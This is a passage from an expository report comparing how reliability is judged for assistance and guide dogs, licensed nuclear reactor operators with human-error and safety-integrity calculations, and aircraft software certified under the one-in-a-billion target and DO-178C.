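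ADI also required at least three tasks that help with the client's disability. In *Paws and reflect*, Warda (2025) criticises such minimums from experience as a guide-dog instructor and exam supervisor. Someone with diabetes who needs a dog for only two tasks may teach it to pick up socks just to pass the exam. Warda would accept a single task if it is essential and the dog performs it reliably.

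### From a percentage to an assessor's judgment

By 2023 ADI had dropped the percentage. Its *2023 Accreditation Manual* requires dogs to respond "on a consistent basis" to the first request in all public and home environments, and the assessor ticks "yes" or "no". ADI's *2023 Compliance Guidance Notes* let a client "reset" a dog that fails to respond and try again, but the client shouldn't routinely have to repeat a request. The dog may be distracted by food or another animal as long as it willingly returns to work. The notes say nobody expects the dogs to be "perfect" and tell assessors to consider each dog's experience and surroundings.

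ADI's assessors judge the training organisation rather than certify each dog. They watch some of its trainers and clients at work, and the organisation must renew its accreditation every five years. It decides for itself when a dog is ready, and must be able to document that the dog is mature and "reliable in its role".

Other standards also rely on judgment. The International Guide Dog Federation's *Standards 2026* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, require a guide dog to respond "appropriately" to cues such as "sit" and "stay" in any social setting. A draft European standard on training, in iTeh Standards' *Assistance dogs* (2024), requires working skills that are "reliable and repeatable". It is more exact about recovery from a fright, and suggests that a dog should be calm and working again within one or two minutes of a loud noise. The draft is part of the EN 17984 series, which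 is still incomplete. The British standards body released another part, *BS EN 17984-5 Assistance dogs* (2026), as a draft for comment in April 2026.

It's hard to tell whether ADI's change lowered the standard. One assessor may take "consistent" to mean 95% and another 80%. Outsiders can't easily check, because ADI gives its full standards only to its members and candidates, and to some universities and government agencies that ask. But the old rule didn't set a number of trials, so assessors probably relied on their judgment then too. The change most clearly hurts clients, because someone whose dog ignores 30 of 100 first requests can no longer point to a number that the dog has failed to meet.

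### The Public Access Test

ADI's Public Access Test checks that a dog behaves well in public and that its client can control it. ADI says this test does not replace a test of the dog's tasks, so a guide dog could pass without showing that it can guide a person.

*Scoring Factors of the Assistance Dogs Public Access Certification Test*, a version of ADI's test on an Australian Human Rights Commission website, has 15 stages. ADI supplies its test on request, and the current form may differ. In this version, the dog gets out of a vehicle, walks calmly past traffic, waits at a door and follows its handler through a building. It comes when called, then sits and lies down near food. It must stay sitting while a trolley passes and a stranger pets it, and stay lying down while a child approaches and a stranger steps over it. Later it must cope with a loud noise, lie quietly in a restaurant and retrieve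 a dumbbell.

| Type of item | Number of items | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rated "always", "most of the time", "some of the time" or "never" | 14 | "Always" or "most of the time" on all 14 |
| Actions marked "appropriately executed" or "not achieved" | 26 | 21 |
| Yes/no items with an asterisk | 19 | 19 |
| Yes/no items without an asterisk | 5 | None, if all 19 items with an asterisk are "yes" |

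"Most of the time" means more than half, so a dog passes that item if it stops six out of every ten times its handler does. The standard for the 26 actions is also fairly lenient. If the actions are independent, a dog with a 90% chance of getting each one right passes this part 96% of the time, and one with an 80% chance passes 58% of the time.

The 19 items with an asterisk, which include staying calm around traffic and leaving food alone, are stricter because a single "no" fails the team. A dog with a 90% chance of passing each item would pass all 19 only 14% of the time. To pass them all nine times out of ten, it would need about a 99.4% chance on each.

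The score sheet also requires at least 19 "yes" answers out of 24, but this adds nothing, because the 19 items with an asterisk are already compulsory. A team can therefore fail all five of the other items and still pass the test. One of the five requires the dog to show no aggression or undue stress while another person holds the lead and the dog's partner walks ten metres away. By the scoring rules alone, a dog that growled at that person could still pass.

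### Missed commands and aggression

ADI's former standards had a separate rule on aggression, under which members could not "train, place, or certify dogs with any aggressive behavior". The International Guide Dog Federation also requires organisations to assess dogs before formal training, and doesn't accept a dog that is aggressive "in any way". A dog may therefore miss some commands and still qualify, but any aggression rules it out.

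This makes sense because a handler can often correct a missed command by repeating it, but nobody can undo a bite. The person bitten may be a passer-by who never agreed to the risk. In *Dogs behaving badly*, ADI's executive director gives another reason to be strict about behaviour in public, which is that badly behaved dogs give responsible teams a bad name and make airlines and taxi drivers wary of letting dogs on board (Locklin, 2026). One dog's behaviour can therefore make life harder for other disabled people.

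A short test can't show that a dog is never aggressive. A dog that bites one stranger in 10,000 would pass a test with 20 strangers 99.8% of the time, but would bite about twice a year if it met 50 strangers a day. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 encounters without a bite.

ADI requires an organisation to work with each dog for at least six months and keep training records. A dog that meets 20 strangers a day will have about 3,600 encounters over six months. If it bites no one, its bite rate is probably below one in 1,200 encounters. This is much stronger evidence than an afternoon's test, but it is far from proof that the dog will never bite.

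### Intelligent disobedience

A guide dog sometimes has to refuse a command that would endanger its handler. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience. *Seeing Eye Dogs*, from the American guide-dog school The Seeing Eye, explains how it works at a road crossing. The handler listens to the traffic and says "forward" when it is moving parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars that turn across their path or run a red light, and stays where it is until the way is clear. The Seeing Eye's *Stage 3* (2024) gives another example, a command to step off the edge of a subway platform when no train is there.

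The International Guide Dog Federation gives the dog only a narrow power to refuse. The handler decides when to start crossing. The dog must stop or refuse to move if the pair might collide with a vehicle, and must not set off again until it is safe, "even if instructed to do so". Letting the dog refuse a crossing but not start one is sensible because a mistaken refusal at the kerb usually causes a short delay, while a mistaken start could kill them both.

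A score based only on obedience would count every refusal as a failure. Suppose a handler says "forward" 100 times, and five of those commands would lead into danger. A dog that always obeys scores 100% and walks into danger five times. A dog that refuses only the five dangerous commands scores 95%. A dog that ignores one command in ten at random scores about 90%, enough for the old threshold set by Assistance Dogs International (ADI), but it will usually obey four or five of the dangerous commands.

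A useful test would score dangerous and safe commands separately. The newer wording has an advantage here, because refusing can be an "appropriate" response.

The Seeing Eye chooses dogs that enjoy cooperating with people, so its trainers have to teach them when to disobey. According to Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience?* (2025), this training begins after a dog has learned to walk in harness, stop at kerbs and avoid obstacles. Trainers then stage risky situations. In one, the handler says "forward" as a silent electric scooter goes past, and the dog earns praise for waiting.

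The Canadian organisation CNIB uses a method called active interference, described in its *Inside Scoop*. The handler deliberately makes a task harder, for example by following badly, stepping over a kerb or drawing the dog off its line, and the dog has to carry on as trained. CNIB calls this a delicate process and gives the dog more rewards during it to avoid confusing the dog, which might otherwise start ignoring its handler without good reason.

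Guide-dog schools test their dogs by having blindfolded instructors walk with them. Instructors at The Seeing Eye do this with each dog halfway through its four months of training, and again on a harder route at the start of the fourth month. The blindfold keeps the instructor from unconsciously cueing the dog. A training manager follows close behind to keep the pair safe and judge their work. The International Guide Dog Federation also requires a qualified instructor to assess every dog before it goes to a client, and to wear a blindfold for part of the assessment.

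A blindfolded walk is a realistic test of guiding, but it tests refusal of unsafe commands only if a danger arises or someone stages one. The Federation sets no minimum number of dangers and no pass rate for refusals. Even if a dog refused all ten unsafe commands in a test, its true rate of failing to refuse could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

The handler also listens to the traffic, so the dog isn't the only safeguard. If the handler misjudges one crossing in 100 and the dog independently misses one danger in ten, they will fail together at about one crossing in 1,000. Heavy rain can hamper both of them, but the dog may easily see a quiet electric car that the handler can't hear.

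### Animals as a model for robot partners

Some researchers think that people's experience of working with animals can help them work with robots. *Human-Animal Trust as an Analog for Human-Robot Trust* (Billings, Schaefer and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, used the comparison with animals because there was little research on trust in robots and experiments with real robots were difficult and expensive. *Human-Animal Teams As An Analog For Future Human-Robot Teams* (Phillips, Ososky and colleagues, 2012) described a range of abilities in human-animal teams that could guide robot design. *Human-animal teams as an analog for future human-robot teams* (Phillips, Schaefer and colleagues, 2016) applied the comparison to both design and trust.

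*Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming* argues that people can recognise an animal's limits more easily than a robot's because they know animals much better. It also argues that robots designed around the relationship between people and animals would help people trust them to the right degree. For instance, nobody expects a guide dog to read a street sign, but it may be less obvious what a robot guide can't do.

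This claim about what people expect needs testing, and Kapalo, Phillips and Fiore (2016) suggested ways to test it in *The Application And Extension Of The Human-Animal Team Model*. If a robot reminds people of a dog, they could also wrongly assume that it has a dog's other qualities, such as an attachment to its owner.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that people who work with opaque AI systems should see themselves as "handlers" rather than "users", partly because the term makes clear that they are responsible for the results. Wood also uses dogs to show how training affects the way an agent carries out an instruction. A hunting dog and a guide dog told to "fetch" may both bring back the object, but the hunting dog will race off with little regard for obstacles, while the guide dog will put its handler's safety first. A test that recorded only whether the object came back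 would not detect this difference.

Wood attributes trust largely to familiarity. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Such trust is a weak basis for an acceptance threshold, because it doesn't make the agent reliable. Wood acknowledges that owners aren't always better at predicting what their pets will do, though they may notice when something is wrong. Familiarity may therefore be more useful for supervising an agent than for deciding whether to approve it. Wood also accepts that some parts of people's relationships with animals shouldn't carry over to machines.

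Cohen, Grimm and colleagues (2025) point out in *Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together* that relationships with animals are more social and emotional than those with robots, because people and animals have a long evolutionary history together. They also think that for a machine, reliability may mean working without breaking, while for an animal it may mean keeping to its training and its handler's commands. A language-model agent is closer to the animal, because it can be in working order and still not do what someone told it to.

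In security screening, Cohen and colleagues note, dog handlers often work only with particular dogs, while X-ray operators move between machines because they expect much the same performance from each. Testers can likewise combine results from many copies of one AI model, whereas a guide-dog school has to assess every dog. But what a handler learns about a dog may stay useful for longer than what people learn about an AI system. Some guide dogs pull harder over time, and their handlers learn to expect and correct this. A software update can change an AI system overnight, before the people who work with it can adjust.

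## Control-room operators in nuclear and process plants

Control-room operators in nuclear power stations, refineries and chemical plants spend most of their shifts watching equipment that is working normally. They matter most when something breaks and an alarm sounds. Engineers who design the plant's protection must estimate how often an operator will respond correctly, because that determines how reliable the automatic equipment must be. So they assign the operator a probability of failure on demand, as they do for a valve.

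Licensing authorities work differently. They set examinations with pass marks, and a licence doesn't state how often its holder will fail in an emergency.

### Licensing a US reactor operator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators, who work the controls, and senior reactor operators, who may also direct others. Applicants must have a medical examination and pass a written examination and an operating test. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* sets the written pass mark at 80% and forbids rounding up. Applicants for a senior licence also need at least 70% on the questions specific to that job.

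The operating test starts with a walkthrough, in which the applicant carries out separate tasks. In the working plant, the applicant describes each action instead of performing it. To close a valve, for example, the applicant has to explain which way the wheel turns and what shows that the valve has shut. Pointing at the valve and saying that it is closed earns no credit. Most applicants must complete at least 12 of 15 tasks correctly. If results on the tasks are independent, someone who gets 90% of tasks right passes 94% of the time, and someone who gets 80% right passes 65% of the time.

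The rest of the operating test takes place in a simulator, normally one that reproduces the plant's control room. A scenario usually lasts 60 to 90 minutes. Instruments or pumps fail, and then a larger accident begins, such as a leak of reactor coolant. Before the test, the examiners mark some of the necessary actions as critical tasks because they matter for the safety of the plant and the public. One example is switching off a reactor coolant pump during a small leak.

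Each critical task needs a signal for the crew to act, feedback on what the action achieved, a real possibility of success and a measurable standard. The NRC's example of a bad standard is to start a pump if the pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch, because an operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still have met it. Examiners therefore have to agree beforehand on the latest acceptable point for the crew to act.

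An applicant who fails more than one critical task fails the simulator test. An applicant who fails only one loses more points than for any other kind of error but can still pass. The examiners can also add a critical task afterwards if an applicant's mistake has endangered the plant. Without that rule, an applicant could do serious damage in a way nobody had foreseen and lose few points.

Examiners count an applicant's error even when a colleague catches it, and they grade the applicant on what would have happened without the correction. This is stricter than real work, where crews check each other's actions, but it makes sense because the licence belongs to the individual and the colleague who caught the error may not be on the next shift.

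A licence covers one plant and lasts up to six years. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* also requires a medical examination every two years and at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who works fewer shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming normal duty. Operators also retrain in cycles of up to 24 months, with a written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year.

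The rules on retesting are strict too. An applicant who fails can reapply after two months, then six months after a second failure and two years after each later one. Each time, the employer must describe the applicant's extra training. Standard 092 has a similar rule for explosives dog teams that fail. The delays for operators also limit the number of attempts.

### Passing an examination and performing at work

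The NRC acknowledges that operators taking the simulator test expect something to happen. It advises examiners not to leave long gaps between events, because waiting can cause undue stress. At work, an operator may wait years for a serious accident. A pass therefore shows that someone can handle an emergency when they are expecting one, but it is weaker evidence that they would notice one during an ordinary night shift.

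Certified staff can do badly when tested without warning, as airport security shows. Screeners at US airports must complete training, pass an exam and have their skills reviewed every year. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security, posing as passengers, got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. One tester set off a metal detector, and the screeners who then searched him missed a fake explosive taped to his back. Officials confirmed the figures to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. The department reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which employs the screeners, according to Fortune (2015).

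Three detections in 70 tests put the detection rate between about 1% and 12%, at 95% confidence, so bad luck can't explain the result. But the testers were trying to beat the system, and an ordinary passenger with a forgotten knife would be easier to catch. The figures also don't measure how often screeners stopped harmless passengers.

Much of the design remains secret. Roth (2015), the department's inspector general, told Congress that the tests had met government auditing standards but that the validated results were classified. ABC News had reported tests at dozens of airports, while The Washington Times (2015) put the number at eight and reported that Roth's investigators blamed technology and procedures as well as human error. In his later testimony, *Frustrated Travelers*, Roth (2016) said the tests covered the software that automatically recognises suspicious objects. The 95% is therefore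 a failure rate for the whole checkpoint, and nobody outside the department can tell how much of it was due to the screeners.

A new round of tests in 2017 produced a failure rate of about 80%, according to an unnamed source quoted in International Airport Review's *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*. That may be an improvement, but it's hard to tell without knowing how many tests there were and how hard they were. The tests can also be faulty. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, notes that in 2015 the TSA found deficiencies in how it ran its own covert tests.

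Unlike airports, plants can't be tested this way, because nobody can secretly start a real reactor accident to see whether the operators notice. Plants have to estimate human error by other means.

### Calculating the chance of a human error

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that a person will fail at a particular task. One widely used method is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which the British ergonomist Jeremy Williams developed in the 1980s. The analyst first chooses the generic task that best matches the job. Each generic task has a nominal error probability for good conditions.

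| Generic task, in simplified wording | Nominal error probability |
|---|---|
| A. Unfamiliar task done at speed, with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 |
| B. Changing the state of a system in one attempt, without supervision or a procedure | 0.26 |
| C. Complex task that needs a high level of understanding and skill | 0.16 |
| D. Fairly simple task done quickly or with little attention | 0.09 |
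| E. Routine, well-practised, quick task | 0.02 |
| F. Changing the state of a system by following a procedure, with some checking | 0.003 |
| G. Very familiar, well-designed task that a highly trained person does several times an hour | 0.0004 |
| H. Responding to a system's command with help from an automated supervisory system | 0.00002 |

In this method, a written procedure and some checking make the error probability for F almost 90 times lower than for B.

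Next, the analyst looks for conditions that make errors more likely. HEART lists 38 of them, each with a maximum multiplier. Unfamiliarity with a rare but important situation can multiply the error probability by up to 17, and shortage of time by up to 11. Conditions are rarely at their worst, so the analyst also judges what share of the full effect applies, from 0 to 1. The formula for each condition is

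factor = (maximum multiplier − 1) × share + 1

and the estimate is the nominal probability multiplied by all the factors.

Suppose a cooling pump stops and an operator has to start the backup by following a written procedure, with a colleague checking. This is task F, with a nominal probability of 0.003. The analyst decides that time is fairly short, with a share of 0.4, and the situation is slightly unfamiliar, with a share of 0.1.

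- Shortage of time: (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5
- Unfamiliarity: (17 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 2.6
- Error probability: 0.003 × 5 × 2.6 = 0.039

The operator should therefore fail about once in 26 such events. An earlier alarm that removed the time pressure would cut this to about once in 128 (a probability of 0.0078). Such a comparison can help a plant decide what to improve even if neither figure is exactly right.

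The figures depend heavily on the analyst. Another analyst might set the shares at 0.8 and 0.3, which gives factors of 9 and 5.8 and an error probability of 0.16, four times as high. If they also considered the job complex and chose task C, the formula would give a probability of more than 8. They would have to cap it at 1, because HEART sets no upper limit when multiplying the factors.

Researchers have since searched about 35,000 papers and found 175 usable sources of data, which mostly agreed with the original values for the generic tasks. This gives some support to the first step of the method, but much less to the shares, which an analyst has to judge separately for each job.

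### Testing the predictions in a simulator

Several other methods exist, and in the 2000s an international group began testing how well they predict what crews do. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) sets out the lessons. Teams of analysts using different methods predicted how crews would perform the same list of actions. Crews from nuclear plants then faced situations that called for those actions in a simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Halden's researchers recorded the results, and independent experts compared them with the predictions, as the NRC describes.

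The main comparison covered nine actions after a steam generator tube rupture and four after a loss of feedwater. In a tube rupture, radioactive water from the reactor leaks into the steam circuit, and the crew must identify and isolate the leaking generator. In a loss of feedwater, the steam generators lose the water that carries heat away from the reactor, so the crew must restore the supply or cool the reactor another way.

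The predicted error probabilities varied between teams. *Improving Scenario Analysis for HRA* (Taylor, 2014) reports that the study traced part of this variation to weak analysis before the calculations began. Analysts found it hard to understand how a scenario would unfold, what would make it difficult and how a crew would respond. This is more serious than an inaccurate table of error probabilities, because an analyst who doesn't realise that two alarms will contradict each other will leave the resulting confusion out of the estimate entirely.

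The study's design made it hard to tell how much of the remaining variation came from the methods. With one exception, only one team used each method, so a poor prediction could reflect the method or the people applying it. A follow-up study therefore had several teams use the same method and compared their predictions with how crews performed in a US plant's training simulator.

Small probabilities are also hard to check with such studies. If 14 crews all carry out an action correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. A simulator study can show that an analyst has badly underestimated the difficulty of a task, but it can't confirm that an easy task has an error probability of 0.001.

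### Safety integrity levels for equipment

For equipment, plants use the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* explains that the standard separates what a safety function must do, such as "close the fuel valve when the pressure exceeds 20 bar", from how likely it must be to do it, which the SIL specifies.

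The instrument maker PR electronics gives the ranges below. The middle column applies to devices that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown valve, and the last column to devices that act often or continuously.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Probability of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
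| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

By the rule of three, showing a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 through testing alone would take about 30,000 demands without a failure, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts and the time between inspections. A shutdown valve can stick without anyone noticing, and the fault then stays hidden until somebody tests the valve or needs it. If faults occur at a rate λ per year and the plant tests the valve every T years, an average fault goes unnoticed for half that interval, so

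probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

A valve that develops such a fault once in 100 years and is tested every year has a failure probability of 0.01 × 1 / 2, or 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range. Monthly tests would reduce this to about 0.0004, in the SIL 3 range, if they find every fault and don't cause new ones. To qualify for a level, the system must also meet the standard's requirements for design and development.

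No comparable calculation exists for people. Operators aren't built from standard parts with known failure rates, and doing well in the annual test doesn't restore them to their original condition. HEART gives the operator in the pump example a failure probability in the SIL 1 range, but the evidence for that figure is very different from the evidence for an equipment failure rate.

### How much credit an operator gets

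Layer-of-protection analysis includes the operator and the equipment in one calculation. The analyst estimates how often something goes wrong, then multiplies by the failure probability of each independent safeguard. If the result is above the tolerable limit, the plant needs another safeguard or a better one.

In a hypothetical chemical reactor, the cooling fails once a year, and each failure causes an explosion unless something stops the reaction. The company will tolerate one explosion in 100,000 years. An alarm alerts an operator, who can stop the reaction by hand. Analysts customarily assume that the operator will fail about one time in ten. That leaves about one unhandled cooling failure every ten years, and an automatic shutdown device has to stop enough of these to meet the company's limit.

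Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* gives the formula for the device. Its allowed failure probability is the tolerable rate of accidents divided by the rate of demands on it:

0.00001 per year / 0.1 per year = 0.0001

The device may fail only once in 10,000 demands, the most demanding end of SIL 3, so it has to be a thousand times as reliable as the operator. It has to be this reliable because it must provide whatever risk reduction the other safeguards don't. Nobody has shown that devices in general are a thousand times better than people. If the plant added an independent relief valve that failed once in 100 demands, the shutdown device could also fail once in 100 demands.

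A company can claim even a one-in-ten failure rate only if the operator has an alarm separate from whatever caused the problem, enough time to act and a clear procedure to follow. The 10% limit is higher than the 3.9% calculated in the HEART example, but that calculation covered only the operator's action, and the alarm can fail too. The second analyst got 16% for the same job. A round, cautious figure prevents a company from making an unsafe plant acceptable on paper by choosing optimistic shares.

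The calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the shutdown device both read the temperature from one sensor, which is faulty 1% of the time. The operator and the device then fail together at least once in 100 cooling failures, instead of once in 100,000, and an explosion would happen about once a century. This is a common-cause failure, like two rats both missing a deeply buried mine, and a second operator watching the same screen wouldn't prevent it.

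One objection to this treatment of people is that it counts only the response the analyst has planned for. Operators also notice strange noises, question readings that don't fit together and improvise when the procedure doesn't cover what has happened, none of which a shutdown valve does. But they sometimes cause the accidents that the safeguards have to stop. The usual credit leaves out both effects, so it measures the value of one safeguard rather than the value of having people in the control room.

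### AI in safety functions

An AI system could enter this calculation in several places. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. A plant needs very different evidence in each case.

Reliability is hardest to demonstrate when AI is part of the safety function itself. A neural network that reads the sensors and decides when to shut down the chemical reactor would need a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. The λ × T / 2 formula couldn't establish this because it covers parts that break, and a network can misjudge an unfamiliar pattern of readings when nothing is broken. Testing would take about 30,000 realistic emergencies without a failure. A plant that has one cooling failure a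 year would have to simulate them, so the result would be only as good as the simulation.

Using AI to run a reactor is easier to justify if a conventional device can shut the reactor down (the next section describes such runtime monitors in aircraft). The AI's mistakes still matter because each one may require the device to work. If the AI causes ten dangerous overheatings a year instead of one, the device must be a tenth as likely to fail each time to keep the risk the same. A company could therefore save money on operation but need a much more expensive safety system.

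When engineers use AI only to design a safety function, they can inspect and test the finished product before anyone relies on it. The risk is that they miss an error because the design looks plausible, or use the same AI to design the function and check it.

TR 5469 offers guidance rather than requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out. ISO and IEC are turning it into a series, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* lists the same three uses of AI in the scope of the guidance, and BSI says the series includes specific details on machine learning. The work has been slow. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024, and the examples part was still a committee draft when a round of comments on it closed on 11 April 2026.

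Nuclear regulators have also been cautious. In September 2024 the NRC, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published a joint paper on AI. ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024) calls it the first set of principles on nuclear AI from an international group of regulators. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the paper covers how to manage an AI system according to the consequences of its failure and how much it does without people. This is sensible, because an AI that suggests when to replace a pump bearing needs less evidence than one that can move the control rods.

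CNSC, ONR and NRC (2024) state that their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that any future rules would go through each regulator's usual process. A plant can use the paper to prepare an application, but following it doesn't entitle the plant to approval.

The regulators also say that success will depend on "the right balance of trust" between operators and AI, NucNet reports. Suppose an AI adviser that reads the alarms and recommends a response is wrong one time in ten, and an operator working alone also fails one time in ten. If the operator accepts nine out of ten wrong recommendations, the pair fails at least 9% of the time, hardly better than the operator alone. A layer-of-protection analysis that treated them as two independent layers would wrongly give a failure rate of 1%. To reach even that rate, the operator would have to catch nine out of ten wrong recommendations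 in the time available and never reject a right one. A plant could use its simulator to measure how often crews make each mistake, by giving them some bad advice without telling them when to expect it.

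## Aircraft systems and the one-in-a-billion target

Aviation regulators limit how often an aircraft's equipment may fail, much as safety integrity levels do for chemical plants. If a failure would probably destroy the aircraft, its probability must be no more than about one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour. Engineers can calculate this probability for pumps and wires. Nobody can demonstrate that complex software meets the limit, so regulators judge software by how carefully its developers worked. That approach is hard to apply when part of the software is a neural network.

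### Where the target comes from

The target goes back to the 1960s, when British regulators were preparing to certify Concorde. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets out the reasoning:

- Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours (10^-6 per hour).
- The regulators estimated that the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of them, so the limit for all systems together should be 10^-7.
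- They assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is 10^-9.

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls, whatever fault caused it. The figure of 100 failure conditions was a convenient assumption, because adding up the probability of every hazard on Concorde had proved impractical. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each at the limit, its systems alone would cause a catastrophe once in a million hours, which was the rate of severe accidents from all causes when the regulators began.

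Less serious failures may happen more often:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 10^-3 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to be relied on | About 10^-7 |
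| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10^-9 |

European guidance uses the same categories and probabilities. The limits are approximate. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit.

Besides meeting the one-in-a-billion target, an aircraft system must be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on one critical part by showing that it breaks only once in ten billion hours. A calculated probability of 10^-9 per hour also doesn't count if experience shows that the failure can happen.

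The FAA describes a sufficiently improbable failure as one that nobody expects to happen in the entire life of all aircraft of a type. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, compare this kind of goal with the numerical limit of 10^-9 failures per hour. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a failure at that rate has about a 10% chance of happening at least once. That seems acceptable for one failure condition. But if the aircraft had 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, the fleet would have about ten catastrophes on average. The verbal definition is therefore stricter than the number, unless most conditions are far below their limits.

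### Why testing can't demonstrate it

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes about three billion hours of operation without a failure, according to the rule of three. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 340,000 years, and 1,000 aircraft for about 340 years.

Two papers from 1993 examined possible ways around this and found none. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, considers a system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once every ten billion hours on average. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

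Developers normally fix each bug they find during testing. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to measure how fast programs improve this way and extrapolate to the target. One program failed on 98% of inputs after one bug was removed, but on only 0.08% after six were removed. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed. But the last bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

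Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. The total testing time was 22 times the system's estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130 failures. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the software for a long time afterwards.

They also calculated what a clean test should mean to someone who starts with no opinion about the software. If it has run for t₀ hours without a failure, its chance of running for another t hours without one is

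t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. A 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. This is less than the three billion hours above only because the claim is weaker.

Computers have since become much faster, so developers can run far longer tests in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcome this but point out that other doubts then matter more. A billion simulated hours prove little if the simulator is inaccurate or the program that checks the answers sometimes accepts a wrong one.

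Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the output that at least two versions agree on. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. Butler and Finelli calculate that two or more versions will fail together about once in 100 million hours if the failures are independent. Without independence, the system could fail as often as about once in 100 hours.

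Experiments suggest that separately written versions of a program don't fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for everyone, so one version's failure is a sign that the next may fail too.

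Testing can't rule out such joint failures either. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years and probably never see it happen. Bishop notes in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing can put an upper limit on the rate of dangerous failures, but not one low enough for aircraft software.

### Judging the development process

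For complex systems, the FAA accepts "development assurance", which means preventing and finding mistakes throughout the design work. The accepted standard for software is DO-178C, published by the American standards body RTCA. The worst effect that a software fault could have determines how many objectives the developers must meet. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the numbers:

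| Software level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |

Developers must write down what the software should do, link each requirement to the code that carries it out, and test that code against the requirement. Reviewers can follow these links in both directions to find requirements that were never implemented and code that isn't linked to any requirement, which may do something nobody asked for.

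At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can affect the result on its own. If the software allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, the testers must show that changing either condition alone changes the result.

DO-178C doesn't give the finished software a failure probability. When a manufacturer calculates the chance of a catastrophic failure, it counts broken sensors and worn-out valves but not programming mistakes. These are left out deliberately because, according to an earlier edition quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, no method examined for estimating their probability was trustworthy enough.

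### Does a careful process make software reliable?

Many engineers find this arrangement unsatisfactory. Littlewood and Strigini summarize it by saying that regulators required a very low failure probability, couldn't establish that it had been achieved, and so accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification". They admit that some people called this summary a caricature.

A catastrophic failure must be about 100 times rarer than a hazardous one, but Level A has only two more objectives than Level B. Level A also requires independent people to check more of the work, which should help, but nobody has shown that these additions make dangerous faults 100 times rarer.

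A method's good record doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a company has used the same method for ten programs and all ten have turned out to be reliable enough. Starting from no opinion about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

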